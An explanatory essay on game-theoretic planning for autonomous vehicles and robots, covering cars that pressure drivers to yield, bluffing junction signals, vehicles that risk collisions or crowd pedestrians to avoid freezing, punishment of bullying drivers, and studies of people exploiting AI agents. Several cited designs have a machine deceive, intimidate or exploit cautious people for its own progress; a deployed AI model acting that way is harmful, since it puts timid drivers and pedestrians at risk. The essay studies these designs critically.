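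A car that predicts the driver will always yield will try every morning. It succeeds on the first four and fails on the other eight, for a total of −4. A car that accounts for the rule can try for four mornings, wait for three, try for four more and wait on the last. The driver yields all eight times, and the car scores 8. It waits those three mornings only to keep the driver yielding, though the driver might see this as courtesy.

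In practice, the car has to learn the rule. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to the driver following this rule and to the driver always yielding, and assumes that either type acts out of character one time in ten. The first four mornings don't help it distinguish between them, because each type has a 90% chance of yielding. If the driver refuses on the fifth, the probability that the driver is following the rule rises from 50% to 90%.

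The earlier planners are simplified versions of this method. Sadigh and colleagues' planner, for instance, leaves out any change in how the driver responds.

Sagheb and colleagues then compared the full method with the leader–follower planner and with a version of that planner with added random noise. Twenty people, most of them young men, drove in the simulator. Each met every version 30 times on the highway and 30 times at the intersection, for a total of 180 meetings per driver. The car was again rewarded for the human's lack of progress.

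All three versions slowed people down or made them yield at first. By the end, drivers had found ways around the two simpler ones, but the full method still held them back. Drivers made less progress against it than against either alternative, both on the highway and at the intersection (p < .001 in each comparison). They also found it harder to predict and felt they had to change what they were doing more often. The survey did not cover whether they were comfortable or thought the car was behaving fairly.

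At the intersection, the full method also led to fewer collisions than either of the others, while on the highway it had about as many as the noisy version. A car that predicts when a driver will refuse to give way can avoid a collision. This is a good reason to model how people change, whatever one thinks of how the experiment used that modelling.

### Who gains when drivers adapt

These results support two opposite readings. On the first, adaptation protects people. A car that gains by making others brake loses much of that advantage once drivers know it, and no regulator has to step in. A fleet whose cars all drive alike could speed this up. The remedy then seems to disable the protection, because it treats the point at which drivers learn to stop giving way as a fault and corrects it.

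The researchers, however, warn that if influence is left unregulated, "robots will negatively impact the humans around them". They give the example of a car whose repeated merging makes human drivers more aggressive. Drivers who have learned that automated cars back down may accelerate at the wrong moment, or accelerate at a car that doesn't back down. A planner that predicts this could make the car merge less often or more gently.

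Both readings are partly right, and which applies depends on the reward. In Sagheb and colleagues' formula, the car "regulates" its influence only by steering it towards whatever maximises the car's reward, with no cap on the pressure it puts on drivers. If that reward included the driver's time and comfort, the car's foresight would serve the driver as well, but under the reward used in the experiments, the car uses it to hold drivers back for as long as possible.

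Adaptation also protects people unevenly. It takes several encounters with the car, so it does little for a visitor. A driver has to refuse to give way at least once to discover that the car will stop, and the most timid drivers are the least likely to do that. The experimental results are averages, which could rise a good deal even if a few people kept giving way throughout.

Evidence from real roads is thinner. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used recordings from Waymo's driverless cars to compare how much room drivers leave when they cut in. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of a human-driven one. Location and speed could explain part of this difference, but some of it remained among vehicles travelling at similar speeds (7.51 against 9.25 metres). The drivers may be taking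 advantage of a car they expect to brake, or they may have correctly concluded that cutting in ahead of it is less dangerous. Each recording lasts about nine seconds and drivers are not followed over time, so the data can't show that a driver changed. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that long-run data on how people and automated cars adapt to each other do not yet exist at scale.

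### Keeping the pressure safe

Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, let a robot influence a person's choices only while it can still keep them safe. In their test case, a robot arm and a person reach for mugs and bottles on the same table. The robot predicts a range of likely responses to its plan, then checks whether it could still avoid a collision if the person responded in the worst of these ways. If it could, it may reach for the object the person seemed to want, on the prediction that they will pick another.

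In 1,000 simulated trials with no human participants, the influencing robot took 1.9 seconds on average and collided 1.9% of the time. A robot that prepared for any movement the person could physically make took 2.6 seconds and collided 1.4% of the time. The influencing robot did about as well against a simulated person who never changed their mind (1.8%), because it backed off and chose something else. Against one who always went for whatever the robot seemed to be aiming for, its collision rate rose to 3.8%.

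Requiring a robot to always keep a way out is the reverse of Schelling's advice to give up one's freedom to retreat. A robot that follows this rule cannot truthfully threaten to crash, but it can still take the bottle from anyone who moves aside. The rule therefore limits the danger but does not settle who gives way. *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the approach to language models, covers single interactions and leaves repeated ones to later work.

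In *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025) say that critics could call deliberate unpredictability "a form of strategic dishonesty". Driggs-Campbell had worked on the unpredictable planners. They propose instead that the car commit publicly to a rule for when it will nudge forward at a junction. It always nudges if it plans to go, and sometimes if it plans to stop.

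In the main example, the car plans to go in 200 of every 1,000 meetings. A driver who goes without checking gains 1 if the car stops and loses 3 if it does not, while one who waits needlessly loses 1. The driver should therefore wait if the chance that the car will go is at least 40%. Given how far the driver trusts the signal, the car can also nudge in 175 of the 800 meetings in which it plans to stop, and the driver will still believe it. The driver then waits in 375 meetings, though the car needs the gap in only 200. In simulation this rule produced no collisions, while a version that overestimated the driver's trust crashed in about 20% of meetings.

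The car's stated aim in this model is to make the driver careful, and it gets no reward for going first, but its bluffs work better on frightened people. If the driver's loss from a crash is 6 instead of 3, the same formula lets the car bluff 506 times in 800. Drivers who barely trust the signal fare best, because the car stops trying to persuade them and yields. Peng and colleagues call the scheme transparent because the rule is public, but a driver still can't tell which nudges are bluffs, and few drivers would read the rule. The model also holds trust fixed, although people who keep waiting for cars that don't move would probably lose some of it.

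Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to deal with repeated meetings in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*. They report that their group's earlier reliance on unpredictability narrows safety margins and makes people less trusting and less comfortable. Their new planner rejects any action with too high a risk of collision or of failing to merge. Among the remaining actions, it can favour influence (being assertive and hard to predict) or trust (being predictable and accommodating). An adaptive version normally favours trust, but switches to influence when fewer than 60% of its last five merges have succeeded or when the driver seems to expect it to yield.

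Thirty people drove against each version for 20 merges in a simulator and rated it from 1 to 7. The table gives the median ratings.

| Version | Trust | Comfort | Tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always favours trust | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Adaptive | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Always favours influence | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Drivers increasingly took advantage of the trusting version. The adaptive version deterred this about as well as constant pressure did, and drivers trusted it somewhat more. But they were just as tense with it, and trusted it much less than the accommodating car. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptive version sacrifices drivers' comfort to keep its influence over them. They also tested it on a small electric vehicle, which merged ahead of a human-driven vehicle in ten successive encounters.

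Mun and colleagues conclude from simulations that unpredictability matters more than assertiveness, since a predictable, assertive car held drivers back no better than an accommodating one. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to turn cautious when unsure what the car would do and aggressive when sure, whether it was going to yield or press on, so the result largely repeats the assumption. It is therefore weak evidence against Schelling, whose truck driver wins by being entirely predictable. A test with real people would need a car that always pressed on and made that clear to other drivers, which their user study did not include.

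## A vehicle that does not always stop for pedestrians

A pedestrian who misjudges an assertive car may die, whereas a driver might only end up with a dented door. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) reports that most driverless vehicles at the time treated pedestrians as obstacles, and either stopped for them or drove around them. Pedestrians who know this have no reason to wait, so on a busy street such a vehicle may hardly move. Engineers call this the freezing robot problem. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* describes a hypothetical Manhattan gridlocked by careful driverless cars while children play basketball in the road.

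*Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) reports that people in La Rochelle and Trikala pushed in front of a driverless minibus once they had learned that it would stop. It is less clear that pedestrians do this where driverless vehicles are still new. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained computer models of pedestrians on dangerous encounters recorded in six US cities. The modelled pedestrians crossed more slowly in front of an automated test vehicle than in front of ordinary cars, and yielded to it more often. Many of the real pedestrians had probably never met such a vehicle, so the finding doesn't show what they would do once they knew it well.

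### A game played one step at a time

One proposed remedy is a vehicle that usually gives way but sometimes does not. Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, calculated how often it should give way in a model called Sequential Chicken. A pedestrian and a vehicle move along paths that cross, each divided into squares. On every turn, both simultaneously choose whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). They cannot stop, swerve or signal. They crash if both are on the last two squares of their paths at the same time. The crash zone is two squares long so that a fast move cannot jump over it.

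The model measures everything in seconds. A crash cost of 100 means that a person would accept a delay of up to 100 seconds to avoid a crash. Let v(y, x) be the pair of average payoffs when the vehicle is y squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian is x squares away, and both play as well as they can from there. Then:

v(y, x) = value of the game with these four outcomes:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
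|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle slow** | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| **Vehicle fast** | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

"Value" means each party's average payoff in the game's equilibrium. The equation defines the value of each position in terms of the values of positions one turn later. Since both parties always move forward, the game must end in a crash or a safe crossing, and one can solve it backwards from those endings.

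Suppose that a turn lasts one second, so each slow move costs half a second, and that a crash costs ten. At three squares each, the parties have their last chance to avoid a crash:

| Three squares away | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle slow** | −10.5, −10.5 | −0.5, 0 |
| **Vehicle fast** | 0, −0.5 | −10, −10 |

If both go fast, they crash at once. If both go slow, each is two squares away, and every move from there leads to a crash. Camara and colleagues similarly argue that on real streets, two polite people who keep yielding to each other can be almost as dangerous as two dominant ones.

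Let p be the chance that the pedestrian goes slow. The vehicle then averages −10(1 − p) by going fast and −0.5 − 10p by going slow. These are equal when p is 0.475, and by symmetry the vehicle also goes slow 47.5% of the time. Each party loses 5.25 seconds on average.

That figure is what one needs to solve the position one square further back. At four squares each, two slow moves lead to the position just solved, for a total loss of 0.5 + 5.25 = 5.75. Two fast moves make a crash unavoidable. If only one party slows, it has to go slow again on the next turn to stay clear, and loses one second in all. So going fast averages −10(1 − p) and going slow averages −5.75p − (1 − p), which makes p 0.61. Continuing backwards gives the following odds, provided that the two are still level:

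| Squares from the crossing point | Chance that each goes slow on this turn | Chance that they eventually crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 8 | 34% | 7% |
| 6 | 49% | 14% |
| 4 | 61% | 34% |
| 3 | 48% | 50% |

Most encounters end early, because the order is settled as soon as one party slows and the other does not. The risk of a crash falls if the penalty for crashing is larger and the game starts further away. With a penalty of 100 seconds and a start 14 squares away, the risk is about half a percent. It never reaches zero, because if the vehicle were certain to slow, the pedestrian would lose nothing by going fast, and the vehicle would freeze again. Fox and colleagues conclude that when position is the only signal, the best behaviour for both parties must include some chance of a collision.

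This conclusion depends on what the model leaves out. Every position in the table also has two one-sided equilibria, in which one party always slows and the other never does. Fox and colleagues set these aside because two identical strangers cannot tell which of them should yield, though people on real streets often can. A traffic light, or a rule that the vehicle goes after every third pedestrian, would also get the vehicle moving without risking anyone's safety. The model therefore shows the risk needed when there is no convention and no way to communicate, and Fox and colleagues suggest adding other signals to reduce it.

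### Twenty-seven pedestrians and a very slow vehicle

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test of the model with people and a real vehicle. The vehicle, OpenPodcar2, carries one passenger. Every half second, its software estimated when the vehicle and the pedestrian would reach the point where their paths crossed. If the times were too close for one to get clear before the other arrived, the software chose fast or slow at random, using the model's odds for when a crash counts as much as a 100-second delay. Choosing slow halved the vehicle's speed.

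The researchers had to exclude pedestrians from the vehicle's ordinary obstacle avoidance so that it could play the game, which meant its planned route ran straight through them. A passenger held down a handle to keep the vehicle moving, and letting go cut the power to the motors.

Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times. The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to place a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of their usual pace. They read in their instructions that the vehicle would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to go first. If the operator had to stop it for safety, the crossing would count as failed and the volunteer as "dead".

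The software recorded 5,773 data points, of which 572 were real conflicts. Pedestrians went first in 57% of these conflicts and the vehicle in 43%. These percentages are a poor guide to who would win on a street, because the experimenter changed the vehicle's starting position after each crossing. The vehicle started closer to the crossing point if the pedestrian had won and further away if the pedestrian had lost. The experimenter did this to produce as many close contests as possible, but it also pushes the results towards an even split.

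The timing of the yielding is more informative. The share of pedestrians who had slowed at least once rose along an S-shaped curve, from almost none at four metres to almost all at the crossing point. The model fitted this curve closely, though less well in the last metre, where it predicted that people would slow about half the time but nearly everyone did. Soni and Fox accept that other models may fit better. The experiment also didn't include a vehicle that always stopped, so it doesn't show how much progress the vehicle gained by randomly deciding whether to stop.

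### A crash worth three seconds

The pedestrians' behaviour was best explained by assuming that they considered a crash as bad as losing 3 seconds, whereas the vehicle was programmed with a value of 100 seconds. In the worked example, a pedestrian nine squares away slows 17% of the time with a value of 3 seconds and 56% of the time with a value of 100. The volunteers were much slower to yield than the programmed value implied. Taken literally, the 3-second value means that they would rather have been hit than wait four seconds. For real traffic, Soni and Fox would expect a value in the millions.

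The vehicle's speed is one likely reason. It moved at 0.2 metres per second, so a collision would have been closer to a nudge than an accident. Another likely reason is the operator, who could stop the vehicle in an emergency. The experiment had three emergency stops, and all three volunteers involved said that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without one. These volunteers were in effect playing against a vehicle that always stops, because the operator would stop it for them. Others may have relied on the operator without deliberately testing whether the vehicle would stop.

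Earlier experiments suggest that people's measured aversion to a crash depends heavily on how dangerous the setting feels. In the study by Camara and colleagues, 16 people played Sequential Chicken as a board game, sometimes for chocolates, with two for crossing first, one for crossing second and none for a collision. In *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, Camara, Cosar and colleagues had 18 people walk towards each other over squares marked on a floor. Camara and Fox also summarise tests in virtual reality, where the vehicle could hit people without hurting them.

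| Setting | Implied cost of a crash |
|---|---|
| Board game | Close to zero |
| Two people on a marked floor | Two thirds of a turn, or a little over a second |
| Real vehicle at 0.2 metres per second | 3 seconds |
| Vehicle in virtual reality | Close to infinite |

The volunteers' choices give another reason to doubt that 3 seconds measures what people wanted. The vehicle slowed at odds that would make going fast and slowing equally good for someone with a crash cost of 100 seconds, so someone with a cost of 3 should have gone fast every time. Yet the volunteers slowed at once in 26% of the conflicts. They did not know the vehicle's settings, and they may not have played as the model assumes. *Dynamic Game-Theoretical Decision-Making Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction with Human Bounded Rationality* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that people often depart from equilibrium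 because they reason only so far ahead and make mistakes. Fitting a model that does not allow for mistakes means treating them as preferences.

Building the 3-second figure into a faster vehicle would be dangerous. In the mixed equilibrium, how often the vehicle slows depends on how much the pedestrian minds a crash. A designer who used 3 seconds as the measure of this would have the vehicle slow at nine squares 17% of the time instead of 56%.

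Any single setting also affects bold and cautious people differently, even though the vehicle is equally likely to stop for either. If it is set to 100 seconds, pedestrians who mind a crash less than losing 100 seconds do best to keep walking. Those who mind it more do best to slow down, so the more fearful people are the ones who give way.

### Does a stronger vehicle yield less?

The experiment assumed that a crash was equally bad for both sides, which is rarely true of a person and a car. Soni and Fox say that when the vehicle is the stronger party, it becomes less likely to yield, while the pedestrian's odds of yielding stay the same. But in the mixed equilibrium of the one-shot game, each side's odds of yielding depend on the other side's payoffs, so the vehicle yields more when the pedestrian has more to lose.

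The same holds at every step of Sequential Chicken. If a crash costs both parties 10 seconds, each slows 33% of the time at nine squares. If the pedestrian's cost rises to 100 seconds, the pedestrian still slows 33% of the time, but the vehicle slows 56% of the time. Soni and Fox are right that the pedestrian's odds of slowing stay the same, but they describe the vehicle as less likely to slow when it is in fact more likely to.

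Camara and Fox had earlier given a different account, in which the weaker party yields more often because a crash would harm it more. This can also be correct if the parties do not stay in the mixed equilibrium. Camara and colleagues explain that equilibrium selection in the 2018 model starts from the average of all the plausible equilibria. Each party then responds repeatedly to the other's average behaviour so far, until both settle.

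One can apply this procedure to the one-shot game in which the robot loses 10 in a crash and the human loses 100. Averaged over the three equilibria, the robot presses 34% of the time and the human 37%. At those odds both should yield. As they do, each comes to expect the other to yield. Within a few rounds the robot is confident enough to press, long before the human is. From then on the robot presses and the human always yields, which is also the outcome that risk dominance selects.

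A stronger vehicle does gain, but only because pedestrians give way more. Neither calculation shows a vehicle winning more while pedestrians behave as before. This matters because the 2026 paper's description makes it look as if the vehicle gains without pedestrians changing their behaviour, when its whole advantage comes from people backing down. Camara and Fox extend the point to human drivers. Buying a heavy car can be rational for someone in a hurry, because other drivers yield to it, until those drivers buy heavy cars too. Camara and Fox suggest taxes or other penalties to discourage this.

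### Close approach in place of a crash

Camara and Fox call a vehicle programmed to cause an occasional crash "undesirable and unethical", and warn that a court might treat a resulting death as murder because the programmers had planned for it. But the equations work with any penalty that pedestrians dislike, and a smaller penalty can replace a crash if the vehicle imposes it more often. They prefer to use the discomfort people feel when something comes too close. In the doctoral thesis *Inferring and Operating Pedestrian Behaviour Models on Autonomous Vehicles*, Camara (2022) presents this as the "more friendly" option.

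Suppose waiting delays a pedestrian by one second. If a crash is as bad as a million seconds of delay, a risk of just over one in a million is enough to make waiting worthwhile. If a close approach is only as bad as ten seconds of delay, the risk has to be more than one in ten. Deterring pedestrians with close approaches instead of crashes therefore replaces a very rare disaster with a routine unpleasant experience for many more people.

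Soni and Fox suggest that their 3-second figure may partly measure such discomfort, because the model counts being in the last squares together as a crash even if no one is touched. The figure could also reflect people's trust in the operator, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

How close a vehicle can safely come depends on its speed. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into an intimate zone of up to 0.45 metres, a personal zone of up to 1.2 metres, and social and public zones beyond. Camara and Fox calculate the distance within which a vehicle can no longer avoid a crash from its reaction time t, its speed s, the grip of its tyres μ and gravity g:

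distance = st + s²/(2μg)

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a typical dry-road grip of 0.7, the stopping distance is 4 centimetres at the speed of the experiment and 42 centimetres at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second. At 15 kilometres per hour, the top speed of an earlier OpenPodcar, it is 2.1 metres. A vehicle still moving at that speed inside someone's personal zone will hit them unless they move. Close approach can therefore replace the threat of a crash only at about walking pace or below. It might suit a delivery robot on a pavement, but a car on a road would again have to threaten a collision.

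Even with a slow robot, discomfort at its closeness may be connected to the fear of being hit. Camara and Fox define a "trust zone", in which a pedestrian can no longer get out of the way but the vehicle can still brake. For a vehicle moving at walking speed, the size of this zone matches Hall's social zone to within 4%. They suggest this may explain the size of personal space. If they are right, people dislike closeness partly because it leaves them dependent on someone else's decision to stop, and a robot that moves close to a pedestrian gains its advantage by creating that dependence.

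The substitute is physically much milder, since a frightened pedestrian walks away unhurt. But a designer who chooses it intends every instance of the harm, whereas a designer who accepts a small crash risk hopes no crash will happen. Camara and Fox acknowledge that engineers have almost no precedent for harming the public on purpose, even to benefit a larger number of people. The closest case they found is Facebook's experiment in making some users sad without their consent, which drew wide criticism in 2014.

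Human drivers already do something similar. Camara and colleagues describe drivers who head straight for a pedestrian, or even speed up, to make the person return to the pavement. This behaviour isn't acceptable just because it is common, but it does mean that a robot creeping forward at walking pace could be gentler than the traffic it replaces. The minibus passengers whom pranksters delayed on their way to work also had a reasonable complaint. A little discomfort seems a fair response to someone who blocks a vehicle for fun.

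But the penalty falls more on cautious pedestrians than on pranksters. Pranksters, like bold drivers, soon find out that the robot always stops in time, while someone who is frail, or has been hit before, will keep stepping back. This is the clearest form of exploiting caution, unless the robot had the better claim to go first. Some of the alternatives that Camara and Fox list depend less on fear, such as sounding a horn or spraying water at people who deliberately block the way. But the vehicle would have to recognise who is blocking it deliberately and who is just slow.

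Camara and Fox also expect future vehicles to estimate each pedestrian's preferences from visible features, which could include age, gender and clothing. A vehicle might use these estimates to leave more room for an older person, but it could also use them to predict who will give way. They warn that judging people by group in this way may conflict with equality law.

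## People who take advantage of a car that always yields

Pedestrians who step in front of a driverless minibus because they know it will stop are exploiting its caution. Drivers can do the same by taking the turn of a car that always yields. This is the strongest case for letting machines resist, because the freezing robot problem then holds up a car that had the better claim to go first. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) measured how often people take such turns and tested a way to deter them.

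### Twenty rounds on a one-lane bridge

Participants in the United States played an online game in which they drove a car towards a one-lane bridge while a computer-controlled car approached from the other side. On each turn, a car could move forward one position, move back one or stay still. One car always started noticeably closer to the bridge, and the researchers treated that car as having the right of way. Each person played 20 rounds and started closer in half of them. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

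Eighteen participants faced a cautious car. If the participant had started closer to the bridge, the car waited. If the car had started closer, it drove onto the bridge but reversed off when the participant drove on too. Cooper and colleagues counted it as bullying if the participant forced the car off the bridge and finished first when the car had the right of way. They also counted blocking the car until the round's 26-second limit ran out.

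Another 37 participants faced a car that behaved the same way until someone bullied it. In the next round, it drove onto the bridge first and crawled across, honking, making the person wait 18 seconds. If the person kept to the rule in that round, the car went back to normal. This is a version of tit-for-tat, the strategy of answering each move with the same kind of move.

### Capping the other driver's reward

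Game theorists have long known that the threat of later punishment can sustain cooperation between parties who meet repeatedly. But punishing someone usually costs the punisher something too, and on a road the harshest punishments are dangerous. Cooper and colleagues therefore looked for the cheapest punishment that is severe enough. They call it a Stackelberg punishment. Let a be the car's policy, M(a) the driver's best response to it, and θ (theta) a cap on the driver's reward:

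chosen policy = the a that maximises the car's reward when the driver plays M(a), provided that the driver's reward is at most θ

Without the cap, this is the same kind of leader–follower problem that the merging car solves. The researchers computed the answer for a simplified bridge with four positions for each car and ten decisions each. Even this version has a tree of about 2.6 million nodes. The program works backwards from the ends of the tree. At each point, it records which pairs of rewards the car can bring about, given that the driver will always take the branch with the higher reward for the driver. At the start of the tree, it picks the pair with the highest reward for the car among those that give the driver no more than θ.

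If the cap on the driver's reward is below 10 cents, the car takes the bridge first and drives slowly or waits on it. At 10 cents, it takes the bridge first and crosses as fast as it can, regardless of who had priority. The researchers also say the car lets the driver go first when the cap is 12 cents or more. The formula as written can't produce this, because a higher cap still allows every policy that a lower one did, and crossing first gives the car a higher reward. The car would yield only if the formula set a minimum instead of a cap, requiring the car to leave the driver at least 12 cents.

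In the experiment, the cap was 2 cents. Cooper and colleagues contrast this with two extremes. Blocking the bridge forever would hurt the driver most, and bullying in every round, like the leader in a game of chicken, would earn the car the most.

The thresholds imply that a driver earns 12 cents by crossing first and 10 by crossing second. If the two cars alternate in having priority, a driver's average reward per round is then as follows:

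| | Driver follows the rule | Driver bullies when the car has priority |
|---|---|---|
| **Car always backs off** | 11 cents | 12 cents |
| **Car punishes after bullying** | 11 cents | 7 cents |
| **Car always bullies** | 10 cents | 10 cents at most |

Bullying the cautious car gains a driver only about 20 cents over the whole session. Bullying the punishing car gains 2 cents in one round and loses 10 in the next. The worrying case is in the bottom row, where a car that always bullies takes every turn a rule-abiding driver is owed. This costs the driver just one cent a round, which few people would notice or complain about. Nothing in the calculation prevents such bullying, so the researchers had to program the car to follow the right of way and to use the computed punishment only after a violation.

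The threat to punish is also credible in Schelling's sense. Blocking the bridge delays the car too, so a human driver might not follow through, but a program carries out its instructions anyway.

### What the punishment changed

Of the 55 participants, 47 bullied the car at least once. Both cars behave identically until they are first bullied, so the researchers compared only what these 47 did next. All 16 who faced the cautious car bullied it again. Of the 31 who faced the punishing car, 14 stopped after their first punishment (p = 0.0016). The other 17 tried it at least once more, though most people in this group gave up after a few rounds. One participant who faced the cautious car called it "completely submissive". Another, who faced the punishing car, wrote that one round behind a car that went "agonizingly slow" had been enough.

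The participants also rated how fairly they and the car had driven:

| Share who said that | Cautious car | Punishing car |
|---|---|---|
| their own driving was fair | 32% | 73% |
| the car's driving was fair | 91% | 85% |

Most people who took advantage of the cautious car evidently knew they were being unfair, and did it for a few cents. The difference between 91% and 85% is not statistically significant, so people don't seem to have resented the punishing car much.

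A bold driver has to wait 18 seconds behind the blocking car, just like a timid one. The punishment doesn't rely on fear, as creeping close to a pedestrian does, so it doesn't count as exploiting caution.

The experiment has two problems, however. The punishing car also honked to signal that it had been wronged and would retaliate. Cooper and colleagues found informally that without the honking, people did not understand why the car behaved as it did, and they say further experiments would have to separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay. The experiment also compared the punishing car only with one that always gave in. The results don't show whether a much milder response would have worked as well, such as refusing to reverse when the car had priority and waiting its turn when it did not.

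### Would people do this to a person?

Cooper and colleagues had no group that faced a human driver, so some of their participants might have bullied a yielding human too. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared how people treat humans and AI agents in nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Each participant played a single game for money with either an anonymous person or an AI agent. In the main experiments, the agent made each choice as often as people had made it in the same game, so it was no more cooperative than a person.

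In one experiment, 204 people played a game of chicken with these payoffs, in points worth two cents each:

| | Other yields | Other presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant yields** | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| **Participant presses** | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

If the other player yields with probability q, pressing earns 100q points on average and yielding earns 20 + 50q, so pressing pays more whenever q is above 40%. Among people who played with a human, 69% yielded. Against such opponents, pressing earns 69 points on average and yielding earns about 55. Yielding therefore meant giving up money, and fewer people (56%) did so when playing with the AI agent. They trusted the agent no less, since about 70% expected it to yield and 67% expected a human to.

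In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, 49% of participants cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI agent. The difference was much larger in the trust game, which 403 people played. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. Among second players, 75% chose the even split when a human had trusted them, compared with 34% when an AI agent had.

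Karpus and colleagues call this pattern algorithm exploitation. To test whether people simply wanted to beat the machine, they used a stag hunt, a game in which betraying a cooperative partner leaves a player ahead of the partner but with less money than cooperating would. People cooperated with humans 86% of the time and with AI agents 80% of the time, which was not a significant difference. In another game, designed so that the partner's cooperation could only be an act of kindness, 43% returned a human's kindness and 22% returned an AI agent's. Those who took advantage of an agent also felt less guilty than those who took advantage of a human.

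The result for chicken, the game closest to two cars at a bridge, is weaker than the others. It was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.025), which looks only for less cooperation with machines, but a two-sided test gives about 0.051. When the researchers repeated the game with 214 people and different descriptions of the AI agent, more people yielded. The researchers attributed this partly to less exploitation and partly to greater caution and cooperation during the pandemic. Most people yielded to the machine even in the first version.

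*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) found no difference between how much people cooperated with an artificial agent and with other people in single prisoner's dilemmas, but they cooperated less with the agent when the game was repeated. By contrast, in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people chatted with their AI partner and at first cooperated about as much as humans do with each other.

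### Japan and the United States

How people treat machines also seems to depend on where they live. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, had 600 people in Japan play the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, and compared them with the 604 Americans who had played these games in the earlier experiments. The researchers did not repeat the game of chicken. The table shows how many people cooperated, counting only the second players in the trust game.

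| | With a human | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

The Japanese participants treated the two kinds of partner about alike, and even the ten-point gap in the trust game was not statistically significant. But the researchers calculate that they had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed in Japan, so a modest tendency to exploit machines may exist there too. There is stronger evidence that the gap in the trust game is smaller in Japan than in the United States. The evidence of a difference between the countries in the prisoner's dilemma is inconclusive.

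Guilt may explain some of this. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had taken advantage of a cooperative partner rated their guilt at 1.5 on average if the partner was human and 0.7 if it was an AI agent. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI agent averaged 2.5. Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation.

In LMU Munich's *Philosophy* (2025), a press release about the study, Karpus remarks that "cutting off a robot in traffic doesn't hurt its feelings". That is true, but cutting off a robotaxi may make its passengers late for work. The AI agents in these two games earned no money for anyone, and people might be more considerate if they could see who was losing out. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because their participants exploited the artificial agent even though it was acting on behalf of a human.

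### Which drivers take advantage

Laboratory games have no right of way, so a player who presses ahead is not taking someone else's turn. Studies of driving come closer to that situation. In *Driving Next to Automated Vehicles*, Zhang, Ling and Awad (2023) surveyed drivers online about what they would do next to automated and human-driven vehicles. Some situations were games of chicken and others were public goods games, in which everyone benefits if all contribute but each person does better by letting the others contribute. Drivers with an aggressive style, and those under time pressure, were more likely to choose aggressive actions. Whether it mattered that the other vehicle was automated depended on the driver's style.

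A second survey, reported in *Understanding Human-machine Cooperation in Game-theoretical Driving Scenarios amid Mixed Traffic* (Zhang, Awad and colleagues, 2024), found that people cooperated less with vehicles that drove conservatively. This effect was strongest with automated vehicles and in games of chicken. However, only drivers with a moderate style cooperated less with automated vehicles than with human drivers.

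Ma and Zhang, in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, got a somewhat different answer from 36 drivers, split equally into aggressive, moderate and defensive groups. The drivers watched videos from behind an automated or a human-driven vehicle, then said what they would do in situations such as turning left across the path of an oncoming vehicle of either kind. Aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of the automated vehicle than of the human-driven one, while defensive drivers treated both the same. The automated vehicle also drove more timidly in the videos, for example by waiting three seconds after a light turned green, so the drivers may have been responding to how it drove rather than to the fact that a computer was driving.

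These samples are small and the answers mostly hypothetical. The studies disagree about whether moderate or aggressive drivers are the problem, but none suggests that cautious drivers are. If a company responds to bullying by making its cars more assertive towards everybody, cautious drivers will give way first, although they are the least likely to have bullied a car.

More assertive cars also reduce safety. *Game-theoretic Strategies in Mixed Traffic* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a driving-simulator study, again found that people were more likely to exploit conservative automated cars. But when the cars drove aggressively alongside them, people became more passive and also made riskier manoeuvres, coming closer to a collision and moving sideways more abruptly. In head-on encounters, which are more like the bridge, drivers more often insisted on their right of way.

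### Jumping in front of a robotaxi

Some people exploit a car's caution without wanting the gap it leaves. In September 2026, Carscoops' *PSA* described a video of a man who hid behind a pole and then jumped into the street in front of a Cybercab, Tesla's robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The car stopped. He ran alongside it and tried twice more, and it stopped each time. A Jeep stuck behind it had to change lanes to get past.

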